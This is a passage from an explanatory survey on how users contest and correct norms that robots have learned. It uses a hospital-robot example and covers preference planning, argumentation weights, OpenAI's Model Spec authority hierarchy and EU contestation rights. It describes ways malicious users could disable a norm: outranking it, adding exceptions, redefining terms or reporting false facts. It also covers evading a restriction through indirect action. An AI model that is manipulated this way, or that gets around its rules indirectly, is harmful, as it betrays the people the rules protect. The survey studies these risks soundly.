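That complaint is fair, but the 2023 version of Jiminy has the same weakness. The conditions of its norms can only be facts, so one permission can't depend on another. Its designer would also have to write "court order" twice. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need a richer language, but they consider these cases rare. Governatori says that real laws often have this structure.

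The same applies to a hospital rule such as "the robot may bring visitors into any ward that it may enter itself". In either system, someone would have to copy the alarm exception into the rule about visitors and update the copy whenever the original changed.

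## Changing the weight of a rule and making the change last

The nurse may accept the rest rule as worded but object that the robot gives it too much importance, because answering an alarm matters more. The robot then needs a different ranking or different weights rather than a new formula, and it must keep the change for the next alarm.

### Swapping two goals

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) describes a planner for people who can rank only some of their goals. The user writes the goals in LTLf and states preferences between them. As in a rulebook, two goals can stay unranked, which is different from ranking them equally.

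The environment is partly random, so the planner chooses between policies, each of which covers every situation the robot may meet. For each goal, the planner computes the probability of an outcome at least as good as that goal. One policy beats another if none of these probabilities is lower and at least one is higher. The paper defines two other comparisons, but all three agree when the ranking is complete.

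Suppose the hospital robot has enough battery for one trip. It can answer an alarm or deliver water, and either trip succeeds 80% of the time. The worst outcome is that neither task gets done.

| Ranking | Probabilities compared | Trip to the alarm | Trip with the water | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm above water | Alarm; alarm or water | 0.8; 0.8 | 0; 0.8 | Alarm |
| Water above alarm | Water; water or alarm | 0; 0.8 | 0.8; 0.8 | Water |
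| Unranked | Alarm; water | 0.8; 0 | 0; 0.8 | None |

Swapping the ranking of the two goals reverses the decision. If the goals are unranked, both policies remain candidates, and the planner picks the one with the higher weighted sum of these probabilities.

Even a complete ranking may not determine which policy the robot should choose. If the trip to the alarm succeeds only 60% of the time and the water trip 90%, the first row becomes 0.6 and 0.6 for the alarm trip against 0 and 0.9 for the water trip. Neither policy is better on both numbers, although the nurse has said that alarms matter more. The robot goes to the alarm only if the weight on "alarm" is more than half the weight on "alarm or water".

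The planner also counts only the best goals that a trip achieves. If the alarm is ranked above the water, answering the alarm and then delivering the water is no better than answering the alarm alone. If neither is ranked above the other, the definition, taken literally, puts a trip that achieves one of them above a trip that achieves both. Every best goal of the preferred trip must match or outrank some best goal of the other trip. A trip that achieves both fails this test against one that only answers the alarm, because water neither matches nor outranks the alarm. The user can avoid both problems by adding "alarm and water" as a separate goal at the top of the ranking.

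### What the weights did in a simulated garden

Rahmani and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated bee robot that pollinates flowers and has enough battery for 12 steps. Rain prevents pollination, and the robot has to hide whenever it meets a bird. The garden's owner most wants it to pollinate tulips and then another kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. In between are pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds without starting with tulips, and the owner doesn't rank these two against each other.

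The planner's weights apply to overlapping groups of outcomes. The best outcome belongs to every group, so it is always worth 1, and the weights in effect set the worth of the two middle outcomes:

| Worth of "two kinds" | Worth of "tulips only" | Probability of the best outcome | Probability of "two kinds" | Probability of "tulips only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% |
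| 0.488 | 0.455 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 59.1% |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

In the second row, "two kinds" is worth slightly more but happens much less often. A robot that starts with tulips can still reach the best outcome, and if it runs out of time, it has at least done the tulips. For the same reason, "tulips only" is still the most common result in the last row, even though it is worth almost nothing there.

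No weights could raise the probability of the best outcome to 25%, because that outcome takes all 12 steps and leaves no time for delays.

The robot's behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, as the vacuum robot's did with a different discount factor. With equal weights and reliable movement, the robot ended with "tulips only" 69.9% of the time and "two kinds" 5.3% of the time. When each move went in the intended direction only 70% of the time, it ended with "tulips only" 12.0% of the time and "two kinds" 82.1%. A robot with a worn motor might therefore seem to its owner to have changed its priorities.

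Later work applies such preferences to other settings. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) adds other players whose actions affect the outcome, and *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) replaces the partial order with a hierarchy of increasingly demanding goals.

### Asking for a conclusion to be weaker

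A user may be able to say that the robot's conclusion is too strong, even though few people could say what a weight should be. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from such an objection. It uses argument graphs in which every argument has a strength between 0 and 1, instead of being accepted or rejected as in Jiminy. An argument's base score is its strength before other arguments affect it. Each connection has a weight that represents how relevant one argument is to another. The user states how strong a conclusion should be, and the program looks for connection weights that produce that strength.

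Take three arguments. "The robot should stay out" has a base score of 0.5, and the robot stays out if its final strength is above 0.5. "Patients are resting" supports it, with a strength of 0.8 and a connection weight of 0.9. "An alarm is sounding" attacks it, with a strength of 1 and a connection weight of 0.4. Under DF-QuAD, one of the standard ways to compute strengths, the calculation is:

- Net support: 0.8 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.32
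- Final strength: 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.32 = 0.66

The robot stays out. Suppose the nurse wants the strength to be 0.3. When net support is negative, the final strength is the base score minus the base score times the size of the shortfall, so the net support must be −0.4. The program gets there as follows:

1. It increases each connection weight by a tiny amount and measures how the conclusion's strength responds. Here the strength rises by 0.4 per unit of weight on the resting argument and falls by 0.5 per unit on the alarm argument.
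2. It moves every weight in the direction that helps, in proportion to these sensitivities, but never below 0 or above 1.
3. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If it hasn't succeeded after 1,000 rounds, it starts again from different weights.

In the example, it ends near 0.55 for the resting argument and 0.84 for the alarm. Other weights would also satisfy the nurse:

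| Change | Resting weight | Alarm weight | Strength of "stay out" during an alarm | Strength without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| The program's solution | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Resting weight only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Alarm weight to its maximum, then resting weight | 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

All three solutions give the nurse exactly what they asked for, but they differ on a quiet afternoon. The third row removes the influence of resting patients. The last row, which changes the quiet afternoon least, is probably closest to what the nurse meant, but the nurse can't convey that with a single target.

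Some target strengths cannot be attained. Yin and colleagues prove that the attainable strengths form an unbroken range and show how to find its ends by setting every connection weight to 0 or 1. For this graph, the range is 0 to 0.9.

Yin and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated graphs without cycles. It reached the target every time, taking under 1.5 seconds on average for graphs of 10 to 100 arguments and up to 12.5 seconds on average for denser graphs built like small neural networks. The target was always the middle of the attainable range, so the tests did not cover requests near the limits. The tests also involved no users. Yin and colleagues leave meeting several targets at once to future work. The nurse would need this to say "0.3 during an alarm, and no change otherwise".

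Asking a nurse for a target of 0.3 is also odd, because the nurse only cares whether the robot goes in. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the user ask for an order instead, such as "enter" being stronger than "stay out". The method changes base scores, not connection weights, and favours solutions with a smaller total change. It changes only the scores of arguments marked as changeable, so a hospital could protect the resting argument, though there may then be no solution.

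### Fixing one decision or the shared mechanism

If the hospital robot built a new graph for every decision, the nurse would have to make the same correction at every alarm. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls such a correction local. A method allows global contestation if correcting it on one case can improve its results on other cases.

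ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one argument graph for each treatment. Every argument except the recommendation itself has a condition, such as an age range. For each patient, the system extracts the relevant facts from a description of the patient, removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and computes how strongly the rest support the treatment. All patients share the same graphs, so a doctor who changes an argument's base score for one patient changes it for every patient the argument applies to.

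The researchers wrote descriptions of 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four medically relevant characteristics and sex. With nine treatments, this gave 3,240 recommendations to check. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped write.

ArgEval's results depended heavily on its settings. The share of its scores that matched the correct labels ranged from 44.3% to 88.2% across 16 versions, compared with 86.3% and 87.8% for the two underlying language models on their own. This measure is lenient because the score ranges for "recommended", "maybe" and "not recommended" overlap. A score of 0.5 matches all three if the endpoints count. Dejl and colleagues point out that any flaw in a shared graph affects every later case.

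In a case study, they corrected a middling version's output for an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They adjusted the base scores for and against the high dose, and clarified the descriptions of two facts so that the system would identify why surgery was unsuitable.

| System, all using the same language model | Scores matching the labels | Agreement with the correct ranking (maximum 1) |
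|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.75% | 0.958 |
| ArgEval before the correction | 80.09% | 0.965 |
| ArgEval after the correction | 87.84% | 0.978 |

An objection to one patient's case thus led to a net gain of about 250 correct labels. This is the best evidence so far that a single objection can improve the results for other cases, but the conditions were favourable. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the clarification about surgery was bound to apply widely. The paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from the new base scores, or how many labels became wrong. After the correction, ArgEval matched only three more labels than the language model alone.

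### How far the nurse's correction should spread

None of these systems learned norms from demonstrations, so what they imply for the hospital robot is a matter of inference. The nurse's remark that alarms matter more could have at least four scopes:

| Scope | What the nurse might say | What the robot should store | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | "Go in, just this once." | Nothing that affects later decisions | The robot makes the same mistake at the next alarm |
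| One user | "When I'm on duty, alarms come first." | Weights that apply during this nurse's shifts | Patients' rest depends on who is working |
| One context | "On this ward, alarms come first." | Weights with a condition attached | The condition is too broad or too narrow |
| Everyone | "Alarms always come first." | New weights for the whole hospital | A mistake reaches every ward |

*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) derives base scores from one person's preferences to personalize its advice. As with SocialBot, relying on one person's preferences is harder to justify on a ward, where other people have a stake.

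If the nurse doesn't specify a scope, the robot should apply the correction to the current alarm and ask later whether it applies more widely. Guessing too narrowly can lead the robot to repeat the mistake. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a similar problem at companies that use language models to label equipment data. When a reviewer's correction stays in an email or a support ticket, the model never receives it and makes the same mistake again.

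Their main example also shows the danger of generalizing a correction too broadly. In a fictional product series, the sensor name DISCH-T means mixed air on air handlers but supply air on fan coil units, so a correction that is right for an air handler would be wrong for a fan coil unit.

Akhtar and Freeman propose applying a correction to its own case at once, but making it a precedent for similar cases only after someone has verified it. If a reviewer later withdrew the precedent, the system would flag every decision that relied on it. They have not built this system, but it would suit learned norms well, because a ward could try the nurse's weights before the whole hospital adopted them. It would also offer some protection against bad-faith corrections. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) warns that users may add misleading evidence to a system that is open to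 challenge, and suggests restricting who can contribute or giving more weight to trusted users.

### Previewing conflicts nobody mentioned

A new weight affects every conflict that involves the norm. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives an example of a robot sent to a supermarket for bread and ice cream. If the supermarket can't supply the ice cream, the robot may buy it at the nearest shop, for a penalty of 7, or leave it off the list, for a penalty of 12. Suppose the user finds the detour to the shop annoying and raises its penalty to 13. The robot will now leave the ice cream off the list, which the user may like even less.

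The hospital robot has the same problem. With the weights used earlier (4 for the rest norm, 3 for the alarm norm and 1 for each late jug), cutting the rest norm to 2 also sends the robot in for late water. Raising the alarm norm to 6 avoids that but can upset a different norm, such as one with a weight of 5 that forbids the robot to block a doorway that an emergency bed needs:

| Situation | Current weights | Rest norm cut to 2 | Alarm norm raised to 6 |
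|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm during rest hours | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| Three late jugs during rest hours, no alarm | Stays out | Enters | Stays out |
| Alarm during the day, emergency bed coming through | Stays out | Stays out | Enters and blocks the bed |

Raising the alarm norm to 4.5 avoids both side effects, but nobody would think to choose that number without seeing the last two rows.

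The robot could find such rows by searching for situations in which the old and new weights lead to different plans, much as Roy and Huang's program searches for traces that satisfy one formula but not the other. It can skip situations in which all the norms are compatible, since weights make no difference there. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a planning assistant that identifies conflicts between LTLf goals. In its example, cooking dinner conflicts with taking the children to an evening match, and dropping either one resolves the conflict. A hospital with dozens of norms would have too many conflicts to show a nurse, so the robot should start with the most frequent and most dangerous ones.

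### Keeping the correction when the robot relearns

Suppose the hospital retrains the robot every few months on its recordings of staff. If the recordings still contain no alarm during rest hours, they provide no evidence for the nurse's weights over the old ones. The nurse's correction will disappear unless the robot stores it as part of the evidence or as a limit on what it may learn.

To repair a missing exception, the robot only has to store one approved trace of an entry during an alarm, because a learner that must fit every label can't then return to the plain rest rule. A change of priority needs more, because the nurse agrees that entering breaks the rest norm. The robot has to store a comparison that ranks the trace in which it enters above the one in which it stays out.

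*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) shows how a program can use such data to learn both a person's goals and their partial order, in the form of an automaton. Each comparison states that one trace is better than another, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Finding the smallest automaton that fits the comparisons is hard, because even deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete. The program is certain to recover the person's true preferences only if the comparisons cover enough of the right cases. A single comparison from the nurse would therefore protect the decision about that pair of traces, but not necessarily decisions about other alarms.

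A fixed constraint, such as "the alarm norm must outweigh the rest norm", covers every alarm, including kinds that nobody has recorded. A learner that tolerates some errors might discard a lone comparison as a mistake, but it can't discard a constraint. However, a constraint can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. If the hospital installs a new alarm system that goes off ten times a night, the robot will keep going in. The robot should therefore store each constraint's reason, author, date and scope. Akhtar and Freeman propose similar records, which keep the reviewer's reason and the version of each document behind a decision, so that a later revision to a document can trigger a review.

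The robot should also store the previewed cases. If the nurse confirms all three desired outcomes in the hospital example, the robot has three constraints: the alarm norm outweighs the rest norm, the rest norm outweighs three late jugs, and the doorway norm outweighs the alarm norm. Any retrained weights that satisfy these constraints will preserve what the nurse approved. But if a colleague later insists that the robot should answer alarms even when a bed is coming through, no set of weights can satisfy both of them. The robot should then report the contradiction instead of quietly dropping the older constraint, and someone with the authority has to decide which constraint to keep.

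## Who may overrule a rule

Most systems for correcting norms accept corrections from whoever is speaking. The Tufts shopping robot takes rules from any passer-by, while the Jiminy programs require someone to decide beforehand which stakeholder takes precedence. Roboticists, OpenAI and European lawmakers have each partly answered the question of who should have a say, though mostly for other machines.

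### Checking the speaker and the act

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, had a robot make five checks before obeying a command:

1. Does it know how to do what the speaker wants?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do so now, given its other goals?
4. Does its role towards the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. Would the act violate a norm?

In the demonstrations, a small robot refused to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker had no authority to order that. It also refused to walk off the edge of a table because that was unsafe, but obeyed once the speaker promised to catch it. A speaker who fails the fourth check can fetch someone with the right role, while one who fails the fifth has to change the facts or give a reason.

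These checks are for commands to act, and the fifth becomes circular when a person wants to change a rule. If the nurse asks for an alarm exception and the hospital robot tests this request against its current norms, it will reject the request because entering during rest hours violates the rest norm, which is the rule the nurse is trying to correct. The robot should instead test a proposed rule only against norms that the speaker has no power to change, so it has to know which norms those are.

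### Trusted users and irremovable norms

Kasenberg and colleagues raise the problem of malicious users at the end of their 2019 paper. Besides making some moral norms irremovable, they suggest letting only trusted users remove the others. But as the order to fetch the watch showed, people can disable a norm without removing it:

| Method | What someone might say | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outrank the norm | "You must leave the store while holding the watch." | A robot without money steals, if the newest rule comes first |
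| Add an exception | "You may enter whenever a visitor asks." | The rest norm no longer protects patients from visitors' requests |
| Redefine a term | "It only counts as rest hours if the lights are off." | The formula stays the same but applies less often |
| Report a false fact | "Rest hours ended at three." | The norm doesn't apply today |

An irremovable norm needs protection against all four. False reports are the hardest to stop, because the nurse must still be able to tell the robot that its clock is slow. The robot can check its clock, but it may be unable to check whether an alarm is a test.

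Letting anyone add a prohibition can be dangerous, even if only trusted users can add permissions. A visitor who told the robot never to enter Ward 4 would cut off everyone in that ward from water and from help during an alarm.

Making a norm irremovable is especially risky if the robot learned it. If the hospital had locked the rest norm as soon as the robot inferred it, the nurse could never have added the missing exception. It would be better to lock only norms that people have written or reviewed, and to keep a slower procedure for changing even those. How much the robot trusts a person should also depend on which norm is in dispute. A pharmacist may know best when the robot should deliver medicine, but has no special claim to set rest hours.

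### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI has a much more detailed scheme for its language models. It publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how the models should behave and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, by any message |
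| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build on the model, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | People who use the model, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Developers and users, even without saying so |
| No authority | Quoted text, results from tools, the model's own messages | Not applicable |

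For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the Spec's guideline against swearing.

To settle conflicts, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing.

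OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups the rules under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The division of power is similar to before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

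The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the Spec and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root rules. One rule, the instruction to control and communicate side effects, moved from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, because users already had much control over side effects.

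The revised Spec also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A similar rule would forbid the hospital robot from setting off an alarm just to gain permission to enter.

### What carries over to temporal-logic norms

The robot could easily copy the ranking by source by storing the level of each norm's author and letting a new norm outrank only older norms at the same level or below. If the shopping robot's rule against stealing were at root level and its owner's orders at user level, no order from the owner could make it steal the watch. A new order from the owner would still outrank the owner's earlier ones, even if it was foolish, such as "You must not leave the store".

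The authority behind a norm is different from its importance. A hospital's rule about where its robot parks has more authority than a patient's request for help after a fall, but the request matters far more. If the robot ranked norms by authority, it would stay parked. A language model can interpret the parking rule as not covering such a case, but a planner that works from formulas can't, so it needs separate records of who may change each norm and how much the norm counts in a conflict.

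The instruction to do nothing when root rules conflict is also less useful for a robot with duties. OpenAI's root rules are mostly prohibitions, and a model can usually obey several prohibitions by doing nothing. Inaction satisfies G¬enter, but not F enter. In the flooding mine, leaving the pump off breaks the rule about high water. The hospital robot is already doing nothing when it waits in the corridor during an alarm, and the nurse objects to this.

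Formulas have no direct equivalent to overriding a guideline implicitly. A planner can't infer the alarm exception from the situation, so the formula must state it. This rigidity lets a program prove that a user's correction leaves a protected formula unchanged. OpenAI can offer no such proof, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

The proof means little, though, if users can redefine the words in the formula. The 2025 Spec tells the model not to let lower-level messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Applied to the hospital robot, someone who can't change the rest norm couldn't change what counts as "rest" either. They could still report that rest hours are over, and the robot could check.

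### Legal rights to contest a decision

European law gives some people a right to challenge automated decisions, but this is not a power to change the rule behind them. There are three main provisions, two of them in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI:

| Provision | Who benefits | What they can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | A person subject to certain fully automated decisions | Have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
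| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk system | Disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems | Get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

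Article 22(3) covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards.

The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons, which include late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that oversee compliance.

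Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 86 isn't postponed, but it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are postponed. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

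None of the three provisions lets a person rewrite a rule. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan because the applicant has changed jobs twice in a year. The applicant contests the refusal, and an employee reviews the case and approves the loan. The bank has then met its obligation, but its program can refuse the next applicant for the same reason. Under Article 14, too, the person overseeing a system can reverse an output without having authority over the rule that produced it. In the hospital, the equivalent would be sending the robot in once while leaving its rule unchanged.

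The nurse probably couldn't use these rights. A robot that waits in a corridor has not made a decision about the nurse under the GDPR. The program that applies the robot's norms might count as a safety component under the AI Act, but the 2026 amendment excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency. A program that schedules water deliveries therefore probably wouldn't count, though one that answers emergency alarms might. The nurse would have a better claim as an employee if the hospital used an AI system to monitor how often staff overruled the robot, because the Act lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use.

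### Evidence that should overturn a decision

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what counts as a good objection. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define precisely what does. They consider decisions that depend on something the decision maker can't observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The decision maker estimates the probability of repayment, p(x), from the applicant's features x, such as age and salary, and approves the loan if p(x) is above a threshold τ.

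The decision can then be wrong in two ways. It is normatively incorrect if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if the bank refuses someone whose true features and true probability of repayment put them above the threshold. A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, because people with a low probability of repaying sometimes repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods don't give a person enough evidence to overturn a decision. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, something is probably wrong with the model, but the error may affect similar applicants and not this one. They identify three kinds of evidence that would be enough, and all three have counterparts in the hospital:

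- **Incorrect features.** The bank has the wrong salary on file. The nurse's complaint about the slow clock is of this kind.
- **Neglected evidence.** A fact that the model didn't consider would reverse the decision. An alarm is such a fact if the hospital's own aim is to keep patients safe.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Several models have equal support but disagree about this person. The rest norm with the alarm exception and the one without fit the robot's demonstrations equally well but disagree about entering during an alarm.

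The last of these could be very useful for learned norms. The nurse would only have to show that the robot's evidence supports the opposite decision just as well, without proving that the exception is right or having any authority over the rules. But this only gives the robot a reason to reconsider the old rule, not a replacement for it, since the visitor's rule may fit the demonstrations too.

The comparison is limited because an applicant either repays or doesn't, whereas no later event proves that a robot should have entered. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside challenges to the decision maker's principles. A student can use their framework to argue "I didn't cheat", but not "using AI in this exam shouldn't count as cheating". They chose this limit partly because most disputes never reach a court, and a school is more likely to give way if the student appeals to principles it already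 accepts. The nurse may win an argument about the clock this way, but if the hospital does value undisturbed rest above a quick response to alarms, the nurse has to challenge that principle.

### Who has a claim to change the rule

The nurse is the robot's user and can see what is happening in the ward. Mowshowitz reads the revised Model Spec as favouring users in such situations, because a model should warn people who are about to make a mistake but leave the decision to them. Deferring to users makes most sense when they bear the consequences themselves. The rest norm protects patients from people who might wake them, so a robot that let any user overrule the norm would not protect the patients.

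The patients are the ones who lose sleep or wait for help. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. By this standard, even a robot that always made good decisions could lack legitimacy. But the patients may disagree, and some are asleep or too ill to ask. If each of twenty patients could veto the alarm exception and independently had a 95% chance of accepting it, all twenty would accept it only 36% of the time. A veto would also favour the existing rule, which the patients may never have accepted.

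Doctors and safety engineers know more about the consequences. They could find, for instance, that 10% of alarms during rest hours signal a real emergency. Whether the robot should enter also depends on how likely an emergency must be to justify it. With a 10% chance, the robot would enter if the hospital set the threshold at 5%, but not at 20%. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting such a threshold an ethical decision. Expertise can improve the estimate, but it gives experts no special right to decide how much sleep is worth losing for a given reduction in risk.

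The hospital has to keep the wards consistent and answer for what the robot does, which is a good reason to let it decide. But it also has its own interests, and might keep a strict rule because a robot that stays in the corridor is less likely to cause an accident for which the hospital would be liable. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers often have little incentive to give people the evidence they need to challenge a decision. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers in an open market. Competition is less reassuring in a hospital, because a patient can't easily move to another ward to get a different robot.

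Abiri argues for public authority because companies that write rules for widely used AI systems hold something like public power without the public's authorisation. They can imitate courts, as Meta did when it created its Oversight Board to review content decisions. In Abiri's view, this can make how a company applies its rules more legitimate, but it can't justify the company making them. The same objection applies to OpenAI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people can "access, understand, and help shape" AI, but it still writes the root rules itself.

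Abiri proposes giving institutions the public already recognises a role in making and revising important rules. Companies and agencies would publish the rules, their reasons and a record of changes. People could also get an impartial review that can correct "both outcomes and rules". This would go further than the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act, because a successful complaint could change the rule for everyone.

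However, public bodies are slow. The EU postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems by sixteen months because the standards were late, and a nurse can't wait that long for an alarm exception. Legislators are also too far from any particular ward to foresee every exception it needs. They could more easily require every hospital to have a procedure for changing its robots' rules and an outside body that hears complaints.

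These claims conflict less if they apply to different parts of a dispute. Anyone should be able to report a fact, because the robot can often check it. The nurse on duty should be able to send the robot in for the current alarm, since someone could die during a delay and the decision sets no rule for later alarms. Changing the ward's rule affects people who aren't present, so the hospital should make that decision after consulting patients and staff, within limits that a public authority sets. People could still dispute who counts as staff and who speaks for patients who can't speak for themselves.

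### When nobody authorised the rule

Deciding who may overrule a norm is harder when the norm was learned, because nobody wrote it. Kasenberg and colleagues take norms to be rules that people both obey and expect others to obey. Recordings of behaviour are evidence mainly that people obey a rule. Staff may stay out of a ward during rest hours because they expect this of each other or because they have lunch then, and the recordings can be identical in both cases.

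Even an expectation that everyone shares may lack the hospital's approval. Here are four practices that a robot might learn from the same staff:

| What staff do | Do they endorse it? | Has the hospital authorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of wards during rest hours | Yes | Yes |
| Prop open a fire door on hot days | Yes | No |
| Answer calls from private rooms first | No | No |
| Fill in a form that nobody reads | No | Yes |

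All four could look like norms to a program that learns only from behaviour. Sanctions are better evidence of what people expect, which is why the models in NormGym could learn from them. But a sanction may reflect only the wishes of whoever has the power to punish. If a senior doctor scolds anyone who doesn't answer calls from private rooms first, a robot might learn that private patients come first, even though most staff think this is wrong.

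In OpenAI's Model Spec, tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. The hospital gives its recordings some authority in this way when it tells the robot to learn from staff, but without approving every habit in them. The revised Spec also warns models against treating a prediction of what a user would decide as the user's actual decision. A learned norm is at best a prediction of what people would endorse, so it should start as a default that staff with the right role can correct, and become harder to change only after someone with the authority has adopted it.

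Not everyone should be able to override a norm the robot has learned. The robot may have learned to protect people whom no written rule mentions, and a visitor shouldn't be able to make it drop the rest norm just by pointing out that the hospital never approved it. The nurse's correction should also be checked, because the nurse may only be describing another habit, like propping open the fire door.

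The robot's explanations should make the source of a norm clear. "Staff here don't enter during rest hours" and "The hospital forbids entering during rest hours" could both translate G(rest → ¬enter), but they need different replies. The nurse can answer the first by pointing out that staff do go in when there is an alarm. To dispute the second, the nurse needs to know who made the rule and who can change it.
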